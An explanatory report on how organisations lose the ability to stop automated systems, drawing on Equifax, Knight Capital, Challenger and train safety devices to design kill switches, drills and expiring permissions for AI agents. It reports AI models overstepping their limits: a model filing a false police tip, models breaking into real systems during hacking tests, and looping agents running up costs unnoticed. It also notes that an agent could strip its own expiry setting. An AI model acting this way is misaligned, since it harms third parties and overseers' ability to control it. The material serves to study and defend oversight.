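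Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people who see a suggestion first shift their judgement towards it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice based on research into AI-assisted decisions, though they add that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. It suits the benefits caseworker well, because she can assess a claim before the software shows its answer. With a coding agent, it is a poor fit, because the request to run a command is itself the machine's suggestion and the user can't assess a command before it is proposed. The closest equivalent is to write down beforehand what the agent may do, which didn't help Yan's participants.

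## How do organisations lose the ability to stop a system, and how can they tell?

A rested, well-trained reviewer can still be helpless if her organisation has let something she depends on lapse. On 20 January 2017, someone at Equifax, one of the largest American credit-reporting companies, noted in an internal tracker that some security devices were "missing certificates, limiting visibility to web-based attacks." Security Boulevard's *Equifax data breach could have been entirely preventable* (2018) quotes the entry. The device monitoring Equifax's online dispute portal still had no valid certificate on 13 May, when intruders got in.

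### Equifax's blind inspection device

A digital certificate is a file that proves a machine's identity until a set date. Equifax's device needed a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic for signs of attack. Once the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. The portal kept working, and a device that reports no attacks looks the same whether or not it is inspecting traffic. The intruders took personal data over an encrypted connection, and the breach affected 148 million people.

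An administrator found the fault in July during routine checks of the equipment, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. SecurityWeek quotes the report's passage on the routine checks.

The official accounts disagree about how long the device had been blind. The auditors put the certificate's expiry ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says it went unrenewed for nineteen months. Counting to the discovery in July rather than the break-in in May would explain only two or three months of the difference. Either way, the company had almost four months to replace the certificate between the tracker entry and the break-in.

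The committee's Republican staff found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. That is too many to put down to one forgetful administrator. The staff blamed unclear lines of authority in IT management, which left a gap between writing security policies and carrying them out. A valid certificate could have given Equifax a reason to act weeks earlier, if someone was reading the monitoring device's reports, though it wouldn't have kept the intruders out.

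An expiry date protects people when it applies to a system's authority to run, because the system stops if nobody renews that authority. At Equifax the expiry date was on the safeguard, so when staff forgot to renew it, the inspection stopped and the portal stayed open.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, investigated the loss, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how the fault built up:

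1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split large orders into smaller ones, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order. Nobody tested Power Peg again afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on eight servers. Engineers meant it to replace Power Peg, and they reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and no rule required a second person to check.
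4. On 1 August orders arrived with that setting on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent order after order because nothing told it to stop.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff, each naming the error "Power Peg disabled." No one had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails could have warned Knight of the problem, but it hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The bystander effect may also have played a part, since the emails went to a whole group.

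Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or nearly $150 million a minute. Senior staff saw positions piling up in one account when the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring tool didn't display limits or raise alerts, so it depended entirely on a person who watched the screen and already knew the limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

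People at Knight noticed the problem quickly, but the firm had no procedure to guide staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team looked for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have made this mistake harmless. But disconnecting would also have cut off customers, which may be why nobody wanted to do it without being sure.

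Knight had received an earlier warning too. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market-access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### Normalisation of deviance

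Dead code stayed on live servers for nine years, and each year without an accident would have made leaving it there seem less reckless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept departures from a safety rule because nothing bad has followed.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) asks why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings since 1981, although the design allowed for no damage at all. Vaughan describes a sequence that they went through repeatedly:

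1. A sign of danger appeared, such as a seal that hot gas had eroded.
2. Engineers formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They examined the evidence, with tests and calculations.
4. They concluded that the damage was within a safe margin and officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Each safe return made the next shuttle launch easier to approve, because damage that had once been alarming was now familiar. In 1985, after worse damage than before, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, but the responsible manager waived it for flight after flight, although waivers were meant for exceptional cases.

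Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, including those for accepting risks, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Their compliance makes the problem harder to catch, since an auditor looking for violations would have found mostly complete paperwork.

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, applied the idea to AI agents in comments to The Register, which The Next Web relayed in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared the people who approve agents' actions to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day. After weeks of false alarms, their discipline slips, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. He said reviewers likewise do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

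The nurse is a slightly misleading example, because her problem is mainly individual fatigue and low expectations. Fewer false alarms would help her, but they would have done little for the shuttle engineers, who were examining the seals closely and holding meetings about them. An organisation can have both problems at once. A reviewer who clicks through a dangerous request is probably fatigued. Her managers are doing what Vaughan described if they see the figures, note that no harm resulted, and make the new approval rate the target.

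Brandwine's alternative is to make one person answerable for whatever an agent does, even if nobody approves the individual steps. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on behalf of Eric, not that Eric acted. This makes it much easier to know whom to call. But it works only while Eric still has the job, and he may not be watching when the agent goes wrong.

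Amazon has also moved in the other direction. It traced an outage partly to advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and then added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* interprets this as putting humans back in the loop. The two policies are compatible as long as the senior engineers see only a few important changes. The wiki is also a small example of decay, because nobody had updated a page that was once correct.

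### Six ways to lose a stop

Nothing in this table requires anyone to be lazy or to decide that safety doesn't matter. The examples are invented but ordinary.

| What decays | How it happens | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| An exception | A team gets permission to skip approvals for a week, and no one withdraws it | The work goes faster |
| The switch | Engineers move the agent to new machines, but the stop script still points to the old ones | No one has needed the script |
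| The owner | The person named in the emergency plan changes jobs | The plan still has a name in it |
| A credential | The emergency login expires | Staff use it only in emergencies |
| A review date | A quarterly review slips in a busy month, then slips again | Missing a review causes no error |
| The alternative | The people who did the work by hand leave or get out of practice | The agent is doing well |

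The last row is different because the switch can be in perfect order. What has changed is the cost of using it. Suppose that stopping an agent costs C, that letting it run would cost L if it really has gone wrong, and that p is the chance that it has. If a stop would prevent the whole loss, it is worth making when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose an AI agent could do $1 million of damage. While clerks can still take over its work, stopping it might cost $10,000, so the company should stop it once it thinks the damage is 1% likely. Two years later the clerks have gone and a stop costs $300,000. A manager who does the same calculation will now wait until she is 30% sure, and with a fast-moving agent she may never be that sure in time. Her decision is rational, but the company made a mistake earlier when it let its only alternative to the agent disappear without counting that as a loss of safety.

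McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt everyday work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. The American order against Claude Fable 5 in June caused companies mild disruption. The model had been public for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model they had used for two years would be far more disruptive, and officials would be more reluctant to issue it.

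### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an exercise in which a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

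The delay was 81 days. By then a kill switch could not have helped, because the exercise was over and the tip had already been sent. The tip did little damage. The police found that it had never reached them and that the website's records had it marked as spam. But Anthropic hadn't arranged that protection, and a more convincing tip might have got through.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair. But organisations get used to problems when the impact is minimal. Publishing the cases and notifying the agencies involved is a reasonable defence, because people who haven't got used to the problem will then see it.

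Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. The search had missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious.

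Anthropic already had the records, just as Knight had its 97 emails. Logs make it possible to find a problem afterwards, but somebody has to decide which ones to read and how soon. For an agent with live internet access, an organisation could reasonably set a target for how quickly it discovers harmful actions, and measure itself against that target.

### How long does a fault stay hidden?

Riders notice at once when an escalator breaks down, but if its emergency stop breaks, the escalator runs normally and no one finds out until someone presses the button. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which try out a standby safety function to reveal faults that normal operation hides.

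Suppose that a switch breaks at random, at a rate of λ faults a year, and that someone tests it every T years and repairs any fault straight away. Just after a test, the switch works. After a further t years, the chance that it has broken is about λt, so the chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λT just before the next test. The average over the whole interval is half the final value:

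average chance of failure when needed ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

If a stop switch develops 0.02 faults a year, or one every fifty years, and is tested yearly, the average chance that it won't work when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%. If everyone forgets the test for five years, the average over that period rises to 0.02 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5%, and by the end of the fifth year the chance is close to 10%. The switch develops faults at the same rate as before, so the whole increase comes from the missed tests.

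A rate of 0.02 may be right for a well-made valve. We have no good figure for the switches on AI agents, but the software around them changes constantly, so faults are probably more common. The lower row of this table uses an invented rate of one fault every two years.

| Faults a year | Monthly test | Yearly test | No test for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 21% | 63% |

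The simple formula is accurate only when λT is small. It would give 125% for the bottom right cell, so the lower row uses the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT).

The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault, and few tests do. Ending an agent's process on a spare machine shows that the command works, but doesn't reveal a scheduled job that would restart the agent on the real one. Suppose faults arise at the 0.02 rate, a yearly test finds 70% of them, and the other 30% stay hidden until a full test every five years. The average chance of failure is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, more than double the 1% the formula gives for yearly testing.

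Software faults don't arrive at random, either. Power Peg broke in 2005, when engineers moved its counter, and the fault stayed hidden for about seven years. The regulator noted that retesting the code after the move could have revealed the fault. An AI agent's stop therefore needs testing after every change to the harness, the logins or the machines, as well as on a fixed schedule.

A useful test can be simple. In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Trying to load a public website from inside the test environment before each run would probably have exposed the mistake.

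### What a drill can prove

An organisation needs a shutdown drill to test the people who have to use the switch, because a proof test of the switch leaves them out. Someone outside the team picks the time, gives the person on call a realistic sign of trouble, and starts a clock, which stops when a check from outside the agent confirms that the agent has halted. The times for each stage (noticing, deciding, reaching the control, halting) are more useful than the total, because a total of twelve minutes could mean a slow switch or eleven minutes spent looking for somebody with the authority to press it.

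A drill can avoid putting real work at risk by using a copy of the agent with harmless tasks, as long as the copy has the same kinds of login and scheduled job. At least some drills should stop the real agent at a quiet hour, since copies tend to be tidier than the real systems.

Drills prove less than people tend to think. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

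p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For thirty successes in a row, this gives 9.5%, so a team with that record could still have a stop that fails nearly one time in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives roughly the same result.

| Successful drills in a row | Failure rate still possible | Time needed at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2½ years |
| 59 | 5% | Nearly 5 years |
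| 299 | 1% | Nearly 25 years |

These figures are upper limits, so the true failure rate may be far lower. If one of the thirty drills had failed, the limit would be about 15%. The calculation also assumes that the drills are a fair sample of real emergencies. Thirty drills held at 10 a.m. on Tuesdays, with the same engineer on call, provide little evidence about whether staff could stop the system on a Sunday night.

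Testing the machinery and the people separately makes sense. A program can try the switch on a copy of the agent every night and reach 299 trials in ten months. Staff can't be drilled that often, so there will always be less evidence about people. Drills are still worth running, mainly because they reveal failures. If the emergency login doesn't work in even one drill, the team learns exactly what to fix.

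### Planted requests, exceptions and phone calls

Organisations can test their approvals with planted requests, just as they test kill switches with drills. The bank whose staff approved seventeen of twenty planted payments doesn't need to plant many more to know it has a problem. With a sample of twenty, the 95% interval for the true approval rate runs from about 62% to 97%, and even 62% is terrible for payments that should be refused.

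It takes much more evidence to show that reviewers are good, or that they are getting worse. Even if they had caught all twenty planted payments, they might still be missing up to 14% of such payments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 60 planted payments before the fall and 60 after it. A small team can't handle that many in a month, so it has to combine results over a longer period or accept noticing only large changes.

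Planted requests have drawbacks. Staff may learn to recognise them, so whoever writes them should base them on real incidents and keep changing them. They also make dangerous requests more common, which probably helps reviewers stay alert, so the measured rate may be better than it would be without them. Reviewers are likely to resent the exercise if managers use it to punish individuals. The rate is more useful for judging how the review is set up. If most people in a team approve most planted requests, the team has too many requests or the prompts are bad.

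Reviewing exceptions takes less effort. Each exception to a stopping rule should have a reason, an owner and an end date, and the review should record how many exceptions are open, how old each one is and how often it has been renewed. An exception that has been renewed six times is in practice the new rule, and somebody senior should either adopt it openly or end it. NASA's repeated waivers would have stood out in such a review.

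A review can become a formality. At Knight, staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. The original assessment mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, without noticing that this wasn't the same as certifying compliance. A better question for a reviewer is when each control last worked in a test and where the record is.

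The simplest check is to call the person named in the emergency plan outside office hours. The caller should ask whether that person is still responsible for the agent, may stop it without asking anyone, and can log in to the stop control now. Ideally, the person logs in during the call to confirm the last answer. If the number belongs to someone who has left the company, the plan has a serious fault.

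### Working without the AI

None of these checks shows whether the organisation could carry on after a stop. To find out, it has to switch the AI off for a while and work without it. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* compares this with the rule that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. It argues that institutions should require structured practice without AI for workers who use it, rather than rely on individual good intentions. It also argues that rules on human oversight should require proof that people can override the system, not just that a reviewer is present.

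The company whose agent pays suppliers might hold a trial one day each quarter, with staff making every payment themselves. It could measure how long they take to start, how many payments they complete, how many they get wrong, and how many of them have done the job before. The trial should last long enough that staff can't simply postpone the payments, as almost any office could for an afternoon. A trial of several days is much more likely to reveal problems such as only one person remembering how to approve a foreign transfer.

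This is expensive and can cause harm. A hospital shouldn't switch off a system that helps detect sepsis just to test its doctors. It can run a simulation instead, or leave the system on as a backup and have doctors record their own assessment before they see the system's. Some jobs will be impossible for people to do at the necessary speed or scale, even with practice. For those, the organisation needs a second system from another supplier, or a reduced service agreed in advance, such as paying only wages and the most urgent bills.

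Managers can use the results to decide when to stop the agent. If a trial shows that a day without it costs $20,000 rather than the $300,000 everyone feared, a manager who was waiting until she was 30% sure something was wrong can act at 2%. If the trial shows that $300,000 was about right, she learns, while nothing is going wrong, that the company will hardly ever dare to use the kill switch.

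## What should happen when nobody responds?

A manager who would rarely dare to use her kill switch can still decide in advance what the agent does if nobody gives it instructions. It can keep running unless somebody stops it, or stop unless somebody renews its permission to run.

Suppose a company misses the 1 March deadline for reviewing an AI agent that pays its suppliers. If the agent continues by default, nothing visibly changes on 2 March, and it may run unreviewed for years. If it stops by default, payments cease and somebody in accounts complains the next morning, so the company learns that it missed the review. But these stoppages disrupt work, and after a few of them staff will look for ways to make renewal effortless. Railways have struggled with this problem for about a century.

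### The pedal at Waterfall

A train with a dead man's switch stops by default. On the Tangara, a passenger train introduced in the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) in 1988, the switch worked like this:

1. The driver kept a foot pedal in its middle position, or kept a grip on the power lever twisted. Either was enough.
2. While one of them stayed in position, the motors had power and the emergency brakes stayed off.
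3. If the driver let go of both, the train cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. Pressing the pedal too hard had the same effect as releasing it.

Nobody else had to notice that the driver had collapsed.

At about 7:14 a.m. on 31 January 2003, a Tangara train carrying 47 passengers and two crew overturned on a curve south of Waterfall station. The driver and six passengers died. According to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*, the inquiry found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had held the pedal in position. The train ran at full power for about 70 seconds and entered the curve at about 117 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h.

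The State Rail Authority, which operated the train, had known about this flaw for 14 years, according to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's report on a parallel investigation. In November 1988 an instructor wrote to the Tangara project manager that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal if he put his feet at its front. The manufacturer couldn't reproduce the problem at first, but in 1991 it conceded that the problem was theoretically possible for a driver who weighed more than 115 kg. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Letters and risk assessments accumulated for 12 years, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer.

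Drivers tested the pedal every day, and a mechanic pressed it every 90 days until a light came on. It passed these tests and still worked correctly after the accident. The tests checked that the pedal could detect a foot, but not whether an unconscious driver would release it. To find out, investigators had police volunteers of the driver's build go limp in a simulator, and the weight of their legs held the pedal down.

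Some drivers had also been defeating the pedal on purpose. Investigators found marks under the desk in the rear car, where the handle of a signal flag fitted between the desk and the pedal. They found the same marks in all 29 other cars they sampled, but no sign that the driver at Waterfall had ever done this.

The train had a second safeguard, a guard in the last car with a working emergency brake. This was an ordinary kill switch, so it depended on the guard noticing the problem in time. He realised that something was wrong only when the train didn't slow at the usual place, which was too late. High speed probably felt normal to him, because speeding was common on that stretch. In the week up to the accident, 37% of trains had averaged speeds that were impossible without breaking the limits. He also knew the driver as a cautious man, and he was probably very tired. State Rail counted on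 guards to stop a train if the driver collapsed, but had never trained them to recognise when a train was out of control. Some guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers, who expected a call on the intercom before anyone touched the brake.

The pedal may have weakened other safeguards. State Rail based its medical standards on the assumption that the pedal was infallible, and the NSW Ministry of Transport concluded that a more rigorous examination would very probably have led doctors to investigate the driver's heart. An organisation that adds an automatic stop to an AI agent could make the same mistake and let its other safeguards weaken.

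### Vigilance devices

An unconscious person can supply pressure, so many trains also have a vigilance device, which requires the driver to do something from time to time. Mok (2024), in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, describes the British version:

1. The device monitors the driver's use of the controls, and each use restarts a countdown.
2. If the driver does nothing for long enough, a light flashes and then an alarm sounds.
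3. The driver has five to seven seconds to release the pedal and press it again.
4. If the driver doesn't, the device applies the brakes.

The whole cycle can take about 65 seconds, in which time a train at 125 mph travels about 3.6 km. That would have been just quick enough at Waterfall. A study for the Special Commission concluded that a type of vigilance device State Rail already used on other trains would have prevented the accident. But on a different stretch of track, a train might reach a dangerous speed before the countdown ended, so the NSW Ministry of Transport did not consider a vigilance device a complete substitute for a dead man's switch.

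### Renewing without paying attention

Before dawn on 2 March 2024, near Port Hedland in Western Australia, a loaded iron-ore train ran slowly into the back of another. Its driver had acknowledged four audible alerts in the last four and a quarter minutes, the final one 14 seconds before the impact, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024). Each acknowledgement reset the alerting device, as its designers intended, and kept it from applying the brakes. The driver, who had more than 30 years' experience, did not remember any of the alerts and reported feeling wide awake, despite several days of badly broken sleep.

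American investigators had described this problem more than thirty years earlier. After a collision in Georgia killed three railway workers in 1990, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) explained that a sleeping person can perceive a familiar warning light through closed eyelids and make the usual response without fully waking. The engineer on one of the trains might have reset his device just by touching the wiper switch. The investigators couldn't prove that he had, but they asked the industry to study devices that require conscious thought to reset.

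Renewal can also happen without any human action. In 2014 two freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, after the engineer and conductor of one had fallen asleep. Their locomotive had a horn sequencer, which sounds the horn automatically. NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* lists it among the contributing causes because, while active, it stopped the alertness device from working. The sequencer had a legitimate purpose, and it could defeat the safeguard without anyone intending it to.

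After Port Hedland, the mining company BHP proposed two changes to its vigilance system. Alerts would come at random intervals, and drivers would have to respond differently each time. Both changes should make it harder to respond by reflex, though the ATSB report gives no results. More demanding alerts can also distract drivers. ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* describes one person's worry that the frequency and design of a proposed system might create more risk than the system removed.

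Another approach is to monitor the person directly. Mok proposes a system that would detect a sleeping driver in two seconds instead of 65. But cameras can lose track of the people they monitor. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one camera on nine locomotive engineers in a simulator. It often lost track of their faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, particularly as they grew tired. Five of the engineers also wore eye-tracking glasses, and one pair lost track of the wearer's pupils for five minutes. Neither system produced data reliable enough for continuous use. Better cameras may solve this for trains, but they would help little when someone supervises an agent from another room and checks on it once a day.

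### Watchdog timers and expiring permissions

A watchdog timer monitors the machine instead of the person. A program regularly sends a signal that restarts a countdown. If the program freezes, the signals stop, the countdown runs out, and a separate circuit or program restarts the frozen program or puts it into a safe state. Spacecraft use a similar timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If none arrives for too long, the spacecraft switches to backup equipment, which is how Voyager 2 recovered when a receiver failed.

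A watchdog can show that an agent's software is running, but not that the agent is doing anything sensible. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) repeats a developer's account of four agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages to each other in a loop. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. If the cost built up evenly, someone who checked after the first day would have found a loss of about $4,300.

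An expiring permission would have required somebody to make a decision that day. For an AI agent it might work as follows:

1. A service, such as the company's bank, issues the agent a login that is valid until a set time.
2. The service checks the time whenever the agent tries to act.
3. Shortly before expiry, the harness sends the agent's owner a summary of what the agent has done.
4. The owner renews the login for another fixed term, or does nothing.
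5. If the time runs out, the service refuses every further action.

The check belongs with the service because an agent that can change its own harness might remove an expiry date stored there. Hemingway makes a similar point about kill switches and keeps the stop setting outside the agent's program, which reads it before every action. But the sample code treats a missing setting as permission to continue, so the agent carries on if someone deletes the setting by accident. The article recommends the opposite default. The sample would still end the run after 50 steps, a simple form of expiring permission that counts actions instead of hours.

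All four devices have a plausible equivalent for agents. The intervals here are only illustrative.

| Device | Who renews | How often | On what evidence | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead man's switch | The person supervising a live session | Continuously | She is still connected | The harness starts nothing new and ends the agent's processes |
| Vigilance device | The same person | At irregular intervals, several times an hour | She answers a question about the agent's current work | The agent pauses and the harness alerts a deputy |
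| Watchdog timer | The agent's software | Every few seconds | The software still responds | A separate program ends the processes and leaves them off |
| Expiring permission | A named owner | Daily to quarterly, depending on the risk | She has reviewed recent actions and still needs the agent | The services refuse the agent's logins |

A dead man's switch suits short, risky jobs, such as moving a live database while an engineer watches, but makes little sense for an agent that works overnight. The watchdog in the table leaves the processes off. Many ordinary watchdogs restart a program instead, so they could bring back an agent that somebody had just stopped.

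The flag handle and the horn sequencer have office equivalents. An owner may click "renew" every morning without opening the summary, or write a script that clicks it for her. To block scripts, the service can require a login that no program holds, ideally one that needs a physical key. Reflexive clicking is harder to prevent. Following BHP's idea of changing the response, the service could ask a question with a different answer each time, such as which new supplier received the largest payment this week, so that the owner would have to open the records. After several renewals in a row, it could also require a different person to do the next one.

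Such questions take time, though. An owner who spends five minutes a day on each of forty agents spends more than three hours a day on renewals, and she will soon find a shortcut. As with approval prompts, she would probably give each renewal more thought if there were fewer of them.

### How long does a permission outlive its owner?

Suppose that an agent's permission lasts 24 hours, that its owner renews it each time it is about to run out, and that she leaves the company at a random moment. The time left on the permission is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 24 hours, so the agent keeps running for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. In general, if a permission lasts T, the agent keeps running for T ÷ 2 on average and T at most. Renewing early raises the average a little. If she gives the agent a fresh 24 hours every 20 hours, between 4 and 24 hours remain when she leaves, or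 14 on average.

Shorter permissions have to be renewed more often, which gives owners more chances to forget. The last column of this table uses an invented rate of one missed renewal in a hundred for owners who are still in the job.

| Permission lasts | Average time it runs on | Longest time it runs on | Renewals a year | Accidental stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 8,760 | 88 |
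| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 365 | 3.7 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 | 0.5 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4 | 0.04 |
| No end date | No limit | No limit | 0 | 0 |

No one could renew a permission every hour, day and night, so an owner given an hourly limit would almost certainly have a script do it. For many business agents, a limit of between a day and a week looks reasonable. All the limits in the table work only if the owner renews the permission herself. If a script renews it, the agent can keep running indefinitely after she leaves, just as it would with no end date.

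### When should silence mean stop?

Let p be the chance that the agent will do harm if it carries on unattended, H the cost of that harm, and S the cost of stopping it. If the agent would do harm, continuing costs H. If it wouldn't, stopping wastes S. The agent should stop by default when

p × H > (1 − p) × S

If continuing has a 2% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, and stopping needlessly causes a loss of 10, the expected harm from continuing is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and the expected loss from stopping is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the agent should stop.

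The earlier calculation, for a manager deciding whether to use a kill switch, counted the loss from stopping whether or not something was wrong. This rule counts that loss only when the stop turns out to be needless, on the assumption that a harmful agent would have to stop eventually anyway. When p is small, the two approaches give almost the same result.

Nobody will know p precisely, so it helps to rearrange the rule to find the chance at which both sides are equal:

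p = S ÷ (H + S)

In the example, this is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. The owner then only has to judge whether the chance of harm is above or below 1%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

H depends on how long the agent would run before anyone looked. Suppose a faulty agent does 100 units of damage a day. If nobody would check on it for ten days, H is 1,000 and the agent should stop. If the owner missed a renewal on Saturday and will be back on Monday, H is 200, so the comparison is 4 against 9.8 and the agent can carry on. S usually grows more slowly, because people tend to notice quickly when a service they use has stopped. A long silence also makes it more likely that the owner has gone for good, which raises both p and H.

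The rule compares average losses, so it works best for losses an organisation can absorb. When the harm could be a death or the end of the company, the average gives too little weight to the worst outcome, and it is safer to stop at a much lower p.

### Services that can't simply stop

For some services, S is larger than H, so designers have to build a way to reach a safe state instead of just cutting the power. Some light aircraft, for example, have a system that flies to the nearest airport and lands if the pilot stops responding.

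Most AI agents do several jobs at once, and the rule may give a different answer for each. For example, an agent at a medical clinic might renew routine prescriptions, book appointments, and flag urgent messages from patients for a nurse. The costs in this example are invented.

| Permission | Cost of harm (H) | Cost of stopping (S) | Stop when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew prescriptions | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
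| Book appointments | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Flag urgent messages | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

A single expiry date for the whole agent would be a mistake. If it came early enough to make the prescriptions safe, urgent messages would sit unread. The clinic could instead withdraw permissions in stages:

1. When the owner misses a renewal, the harness alerts her deputy, and the agent stops renewing prescriptions. Patients can wait a day for those.
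2. After three days, the agent stops booking appointments and gives patients the clinic's phone number.
3. After a week, it stops sorting messages and forwards every one to the nurse on duty, with a note explaining why.
4. Forwarding ends only when a named person confirms that staff have taken over the inbox.

Staging also gives an attacker less to gain. If one missed renewal could shut down the clinic's whole system, someone who blocked the owner's account for a day could do serious damage. With stages, the same attack would only delay some prescriptions.

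The drawback is that a reduced service may be good enough for everyone to put up with. If the nurse gets used to the forwarded messages, nobody may ever appoint a new owner, and the agent will go on handling patients' messages unsupervised for months. The clinic can guard against this by having the harness call a senior doctor every day from the third stage onwards until someone takes responsibility for the agent or the inbox.

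## Can automatic checks replace the person watching?

An expiring permission stops an agent when its owner fails to renew it, whatever the agent is doing. If the clinic's agent starts renewing the wrong prescriptions an hour after its owner has renewed its permission, it can carry on until the next deadline. To stop it sooner without a person watching, the harness has to measure what the agent is doing and halt it when the measurement passes a set limit.

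### Limits on a measured quantity

Process plants have long used automatic checks that don't depend on a person watching. Perez describes the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts a plant down when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers decide in advance what the threshold should be, so nobody has to interpret the reading during an emergency. In 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

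American stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. An earlier version of this rule did not stop Knight Capital's runaway orders in 2012, because it measured the whole market and the orders barely moved the index. Knight had its own $2 million limit that would have caught the orders in about a second, but had not connected it to the system that sent them.

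An AI agent's spending, running time and number of actions are the simplest things to measure. Docker, a company whose software runs programs in isolated containers, lets developers cap what an agent may spend. According to Docker's *Budget*, agents can share a single budget, so a run can't raise its limit by starting more helpers. The run ends when the budget is spent, and nobody can extend it by clicking "continue". The four agents that ran up a $47,000 bill in eleven days would have hit a shared $500 cap within three hours if the cost had built up evenly.

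There is no spending cap unless a developer sets one. The software checks spending only between turns, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of the turn in progress. If the software has no price for a model, it displays a warning but counts that model's spending as zero. This is the opposite of fail-safe, because the agent keeps running when information is missing. A time limit would cover that gap.

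A spending cap does not prevent mistakes that cost little money. Deleting Summer Yue's email cost almost nothing, so only a check that evaluated the deletions themselves could have saved it.

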